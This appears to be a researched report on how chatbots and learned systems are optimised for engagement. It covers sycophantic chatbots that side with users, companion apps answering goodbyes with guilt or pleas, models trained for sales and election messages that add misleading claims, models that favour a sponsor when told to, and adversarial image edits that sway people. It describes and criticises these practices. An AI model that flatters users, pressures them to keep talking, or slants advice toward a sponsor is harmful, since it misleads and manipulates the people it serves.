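| Affirming chatbot compared with disapproving one | Real conflict, live chat | Imagined conflicts |
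|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | 25% higher | 43% and 62% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower | 21% and 28% lower |
| Rated quality of the advice | 9% higher | 9% to 15% higher |

People who had discussed a real conflict with the affirming chatbot were also 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Critics worry about this incentive because the same advice made people less willing to apologise. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it without reducing its effect on their judgement. Participants often described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair.

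The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare approval with disapproval, and part of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chats nobody could establish who had been at fault, and some people may have been right not to apologise. Most outcomes were intentions reported minutes later. For a more concrete measure, participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50 percent after approving advice.

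### Measuring sycophancy

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are older than those most people were using by late 2026, so 51 percent shouldn't be taken as a current figure. Newer scores are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SYCON Bench, which measures how soon a model abandons its position under repeated pressure, and ELEPHANT, which tests for excessive validation of how users want to see themselves. *Pander Score* (2026) treats sycophancy as the degree to which a model defers to the user's opinion. A model could stick to a correct factual answer under pressure and still take every user's side in a personal conflict.

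Sycophancy has causes other than user approval. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, early work by Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text models first learn to predict, which contains plenty of human flattery.

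A friendly manner may also contribute. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting a reply in a warmer style did not change its effect on people's judgement. The results are compatible because Cheng's team kept the substance of the advice the same, while training for warmth changed what the models said. A company could make a chatbot sycophantic while aiming only to make it pleasant.

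### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and earn more when people keep talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when users try to leave. In logs from three chatbots, between 11 and 23 percent of real conversations included a goodbye, which signals to the app that the user is about to leave. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

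To test how six real apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers held 200 short conversations on each. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages except the goodbye, which came from a prepared list. Five of the apps used guilt, curiosity or similar pressure in reply to 37 percent of the goodbyes on average, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

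In the next experiment, 1,161 American adults each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion that the researchers had built, said goodbye when told to, and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
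| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the last reply, and annoyance explained many of the extra messages after the others. People weren't staying for enjoyment. Three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they wanted to go, many of them politely. This is close to the impulsive self in the two-selves model, except that people stayed partly out of politeness rather than temptation.

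Each person lost little time, at most about 80 seconds in a single paid session. The loss might be larger with a companion someone has talked to for months, or smaller once the person learns that the promised "one more thing" doesn't exist. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, and needy and coercive replies had the strongest effect. A company that judged replies by their effect over the next few minutes would therefore keep these tactics, but it might drop them if it measured the next few months.

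It is less clear that training on approval produced these goodbyes. In 2023, Chai's researchers openly described training their chatbot for engagement. They used people's behaviour to predict which replies would keep people talking, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of several candidates. In tests on real users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer and over 30 percent more people kept using the app. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them. The app may have changed by 2025, but engagement training evidently doesn't have to make such goodbyes common. Some of them may instead imitate romantic fiction and online role-play, where characters fairly often grab each other by the arm.

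Dropping advertising doesn't solve the problem either. Replika and Character.ai carried no advertisements at the time of the study, unlike PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, but they still used pressure in 31 and 26.5 percent of goodbyes, respectively. Their income from subscriptions and extras also depends on people staying. The off switch for simulated relationships in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act wouldn't help someone who wants the companion without the pressure to stay.

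### Competing for sales, votes and likes

Companies also use language models to write messages that compete for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who compared two versions of each message. One method trained the models on the version that most of the audience preferred, and a second also trained them on the audience's stated reasons. Another model then checked the messages for falsehoods and other problems.

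The figures below are for the second method. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the original in 55 percent of comparisons.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
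| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou call this a bargain in which a model gives up honesty for success. The election results fit that description, but the others are mixed. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while selling hardly any better, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The 6.3 percent rise in sales and the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing reported in their abstract come from two different training runs. In the run with the larger gain in sales, deception rose by only 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches.

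One result did carry over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), almost exactly the rate the simulated customers had predicted. The test didn't measure whether the false claims persuaded them. Misleading pitches were too rare in either set to account for most of the gain, and much of the training probably just improved the writing.

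### Advertising in chatbots

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. By October, the advertisements had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Microsoft and Google also show advertisements in their AI services. Anthropic has promised to keep advertisements out of conversations with Claude and not to let advertisers influence its answers, according to a survey of company policies in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

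ChatGPT's advertisements appear in labelled boxes, separate from the answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model infers the user's goal from the conversation and an auction then determines which advertisement to show. Advertisers can pay per view or per click. The system that selects advertisements runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026).

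OpenAI's advertising revenue is modest so far. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) put it at a rate of $1 billion a year in late August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, or under a dollar per user per year. A subscriber on the cheapest American plan pays $8 a month, or $96 a year, which is about as much as OpenAI earns from showing advertisements to a hundred average users. For now OpenAI has more to gain from persuading people to subscribe than from keeping them talking. That could change, since the advertising business was only six months old and growing fast.

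OpenAI's advertising rules are changing too. In January the company said that advertisements would not appear near sensitive topics such as health. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was accepting some advertisers in health and finance, and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. Accepting these advertisers doesn't by itself break the January promise, which was about where advertisements appear rather than who may advertise. Some changes have been more restrictive. In February OpenAI said that it also used people's past chats to choose advertisements, but in August *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the company was using only the current conversation.

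OpenAI says free users can avoid advertisements by accepting fewer messages a day. People who can't afford a subscription therefore get either advertisements or fewer messages. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that lower-income profiles were more likely to see advertisements in an audit with 91 simulated accounts.

A sponsored box is easier to recognise than a sponsored answer. Models readily give sponsored answers if the company running them asks. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle instruction to favour a sponsor, recommended a flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In the paper's own tests of twelve models, users could defeat such recommendations with a short request to see the options in a table, but this helps only users who suspect a bias.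 A model needs only to follow instructions to favour a sponsor, without any training on user approval, so a company could start or stop the practice overnight.

OpenAI has promised that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It has also promised not to optimise for time spent, but it could keep that promise and still train on thumbs-up ratings or return visits. The GPT-4o update went wrong through training on thumbs-up ratings. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues for regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimise advertising and those who train the model's behaviour.

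An auditor could start by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and comparing the answers. But this test would find no difference if a company trained one model on advertising revenue and gave it to everybody, so the auditor would also need to see which rewards the company used in training.

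## Do learned shortcuts fail in the way evolved ones do?

People can also fool the systems that learn from them. A learned system may rely on a cue that usually goes with the right answer, as a gull chick relies on the look of a bill. It can then go wrong when the cue appears where that answer is wrong. If animals, people and machines fail for the same reasons, experiments on machines could help explain why some advertisements and feeds work. Researchers can inspect every number inside a machine and test it millions of times, which they can't do with a person.

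### Cows on the beach

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. Networks that seemed perfect at recognising cows failed when the cow stood on a beach. Most cows in the training photographs had stood on grass, so detecting grass was enough. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

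Standard tests miss such shortcuts because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape. Similarly, gull chicks have a pecking rule that also makes them peck at knitting needles, and nothing in the nest selected against it.

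Animals can learn shortcuts too. Rats in one laboratory found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly, but the ability disappeared when researchers controlled for smell.

Recent models still take shortcuts. *PragMatch* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that handle both pictures and text answered questions about diagrams better than chance after researchers had removed the diagrams. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes the problem in robots that follow instructions. The robot should choose its action from the instruction and the relevant parts of the scene, but it may learn to use an irrelevant cue in place of the instruction. Suppose that in training the table had a blue mat whenever the instruction was "lift the cup" and a red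 mat whenever it was "open the drawer". The robot may then learn to follow the mat, and nobody will notice until someone asks for the cup with the red mat on the table and the robot opens the drawer.

### How tiny changes add up

A model that uses grass to recognize cows can fail by accident when a cow appears without it, but an attacker can also separate a cue from the correct answer deliberately. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a learned model misjudge it. In one well-known case, changes too faint to see made a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

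Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and the weights have an average size of 0.1, some positive and some negative. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change then pushes the score up, and the total shift is

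1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

If the model outputs "dog" for scores above zero and "cat" for scores below, raising a cat's score from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the output to "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.1, they would typically shift the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on one such model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent when they changed each pixel's brightness by a quarter of the range from black to white, although people could still read the digits. Training a deeper network on adversarial examples reduced its error rate on them from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training it with random noise hardly helped, as one would expect if random changes cancel out.

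The sum shows why having many inputs makes a model vulnerable, but it can't be the whole explanation for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that these networks behave less like a weighted sum in the directions that fool them than in random directions. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples result at least partly from shortcut learning, because the changes alter faint patterns that help predict what a photograph shows.

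### Images that excite a single unit

A network consists of many simple units, each of which produces a number called its activation. To find out what gives a unit a high activation, researchers can start with an image of random noise, calculate how each pixel affects the activation, change every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeat. If the activation is a weighted sum of pixel values that can range from 0 to 1, the search ends with an image that hardly any photograph would resemble, with a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative.

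These synthesised images are the closest match in machine learning to a supernormal stimulus. Like Tinbergen's needles, they can differ from real examples by any amount and get a stronger response than any of them. An adversarial example, by contrast, has to stay close to a real photograph and succeeds if the model gives the wrong answer. The same kind of search also finds images that a whole network confidently misclassifies. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pattern that networks label "guitar" with high certainty, and many of the other images given this label look like white noise to people.

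The method also works on brains. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design images that raised activity at targeted sites in monkeys' visual cortex above natural levels. But they measured how strongly cells fired, which doesn't show that the monkeys wanted to look at the images.

### Peak shift

After ordinary training, animals can respond more strongly to something new than to the thing they were trained to respond to. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a green light of 550 nanometres and gave them nothing for pecking at a slightly different colour. When he tested other colours, the birds pecked most at one on the far side of the rewarded colour from the unrewarded one, an effect called peak shift. The closer together the two training colours were, the further the peak moved. Pigeons trained only on the rewarded colour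 showed no shift.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (1999), in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, argue that peak shift and supernormal responses have the same explanation. They describe each stimulus by how strongly it activates each cell in a sense organ. The overlap of two stimuli, s·a = Σ sᵢaᵢ, is large if both strongly activate the same cells. If an animal has come to respond to s⁺ and not to s⁻, its response to a new stimulus s increases with

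d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

Plovers, for example, preferred eggs with black spots on white to their own brown ones. Suppose a plover has two cells, one for the shell between the spots and one for the spots, each with an activation from 0 for black to 1 for white. The bird has to respond to its own egg and not to the plain sand around it. The activations below are invented.

| | Shell | Spots | Overlap with own egg | Overlap with sand | d |
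|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White egg, black spots | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| The plover's own egg | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Plain egg, colour of sand | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Black egg, white spots | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The white egg comes first because it exaggerates the difference between the plover's egg and the sand. Ghirlanda and Enquist call this explanation provisional, since the original experiment did not include eggs like those in the last two rows.

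The formula can also be written as d(s) = Σ (s⁺ᵢ − s⁻ᵢ)sᵢ, a weighted sum like Goodfellow's, here with weights of 0.1 and −0.2. A small step in the direction of the weights can change a close decision, which is how an adversarial example works. The largest step the inputs allow gives the strongest possible response, as with the synthesised image and the white egg.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) reported in *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control* that simple networks trained on the same tasks as the animals also showed peak shift. Their later review, *A century of generalization* (2003), covers animals from insects to humans and finds no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, whether the response is inherited or learned. For example, male zebra finches learn early in life from their parents what a female looks like, and prefer a beak colour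 that differs from their mother's in the direction away from their father's. Peak shift therefore offers an explanation for supernormal stimuli, which have lacked one since researchers gave up Lorenz and Tinbergen's innate releasing mechanism.

The model has failed some tests. It predicts a larger shift when the two training stimuli are closer together, but *Generalization of color by chickens* reports a smaller shift in chicks that had learned a fine distinction than in those taught a coarse one. The model also needs additions to explain how animals respond to tilted lines. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* reports that peak shift emerges in people when something hinders their use of explicit rules. But rules don't necessarily prevent exaggeration, because someone who has worked out that "the greener one is right" will also choose the greenest.

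### Image changes that affect people too

People seemed immune to adversarial examples until *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reported an experiment on 38 people. The researchers added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred images roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. They changed the brightness by up to 32 levels out of 255, which was noticeable but didn't change what an unhurried viewer saw. Each picture appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, and people then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

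People made more mistakes with these pictures than with pictures that had the same changes added upside down, so a general loss of quality doesn't explain the result. In another test, the picture showed something that matched neither answer, such as an aeroplane, and people chose the answer that the changes favoured more often than expected by chance.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points (d = 0.66). Their first experiment had the same number of participants as the 2018 experiment (38), and the same numbers in each group, so it is probably that experiment and not a replication. Their other experiments were new. In three of them, with almost 400 people each, participants had unlimited time to compare two altered versions of one photograph, for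 example to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

Even changes of 2 brightness levels had an effect (d of about 0.2). In one of these experiments, people chose the picture the changes favoured 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to design the changes chose it 85.3 percent of the time. The tiny bias in people appeared when they had no good reason to choose either picture.

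Researchers disagree about what people are doing in such tests. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate how a machine would label images made to fool it, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of this agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour. They found that the agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answers. Guessing is less likely to explain the result for the omelettes, because the two pictures were nearly identical.

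Networks trained on adversarial examples, which researchers call "robust" networks, produced much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used one to alter photographs of animals and showed people each picture for a fifth of a second. About 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were designed to suggest a particular animal, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers.

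These changes would come to roughly 20 brightness levels out of 255 if they were spread evenly over the picture. They often add recognisable parts of the new animal, so people who answered "cat" may have been correctly describing the changed picture. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for robust networks using some of the same features as people than for people being easy to deceive.

Robust networks still don't classify images as people do. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 images, each of which two of four robust networks confidently classified differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 percent), while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85 percent of the time. The networks'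 average had to be 50 percent, because whenever one network in a pair agreed with a person, the other did not. But a network that classified images as people do would have scored well above 50 percent, and none did. In a fairer test, 17 robust networks not used to make the images agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent agreement between one person and another.

### What carries over to people

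The gull chick, the image classifier and the person scrolling a feed all respond to a proxy, and all can encounter inputs unlike those that shaped the response. Searching for the input that gets the strongest response will then tend to find exaggerated versions of the familiar cue. This helps explain how testing headlines or pictures can produce exaggeration that nobody planned. It also suggests that the most effective version will often be outside the range people are used to.

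The comparison works less well for tiny changes. Supernormal stimuli, such as a red knitting needle, are large and obvious, while the most striking failures of neural networks come from changes that people barely notice. Elsayed and colleagues worried that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the face look more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues share this concern but did not test it. A 2-point bias in a forced choice is far from showing that an altered photograph would change anyone's vote.

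Anyone searching for what works on a person also has much less information than an attacker with access to a network, who can calculate the best direction for every input at once. In the example with 1,000 inputs, this shifts the score by 1.0, whereas the best of ten random patterns would shift it by about 0.05 and the best of a million by about 0.15. Repeatedly varying the best pattern found so far works better than trying random ones. Reznik and colleagues searched this way, with 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 candidates in all. If each candidate had to be shown to 12,000 people, as in the test of the two tent pictures, a search that long would take 132 million views, which a large platform could supply but a shoe shop could not.

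The search takes far less effort when a model stands in for the audience. In *Visual Persuasion* (2026), Cherep and colleagues had AI models repeatedly edit photographs of products, houses, hotels and job candidates, keeping whichever version another AI model preferred. The edits strongly shifted the choices of nine leading models. They also influenced 154 people who had played no part in the search. When choosing between two versions, people picked the original about 30 percent of the time and the final version 62 to 68 percent of the time. A recommender system already contains a model of each user's behaviour that could serve the same purpose. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes an even more personal approach, which adapts a network to each person's judgements of handwritten digits and then designs images meant to push two people towards opposite answers.

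A second look usually corrects a mistaken judgement. People with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made more errors on the altered pictures, but their error rate was only 13.5 percent, compared with 8.9 percent on the unaltered ones. A second look helps less against temptation, since the party guest with the bowl of chips keeps eating despite knowing exactly what they are.

People can also warn one another, but a warning has to reach them one by one. The nearest equivalent for a network is retraining, which a company can do once and then use to update every copy. Retraining is only a partial defence. The most robust of Reznik's four networks classified 79.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly and 62.3 percent after an attack limited to 4 brightness levels. An image that fools one network also fools every identical copy, whereas people differ in what catches their attention.

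None of this shows that people are worse off for responding. A network that labels a photograph of a cat as a dog has made a mistake, but there is no right answer to what somebody should enjoy watching. Cherep and colleagues edited hotel photographs, for example by adding warmer lighting, plants and more luxurious furniture, and they acknowledge that some edits may add real value. A guest who books because of better lighting may be happy with the room, but one who books because of an armchair that exists only in the picture has been cheated.
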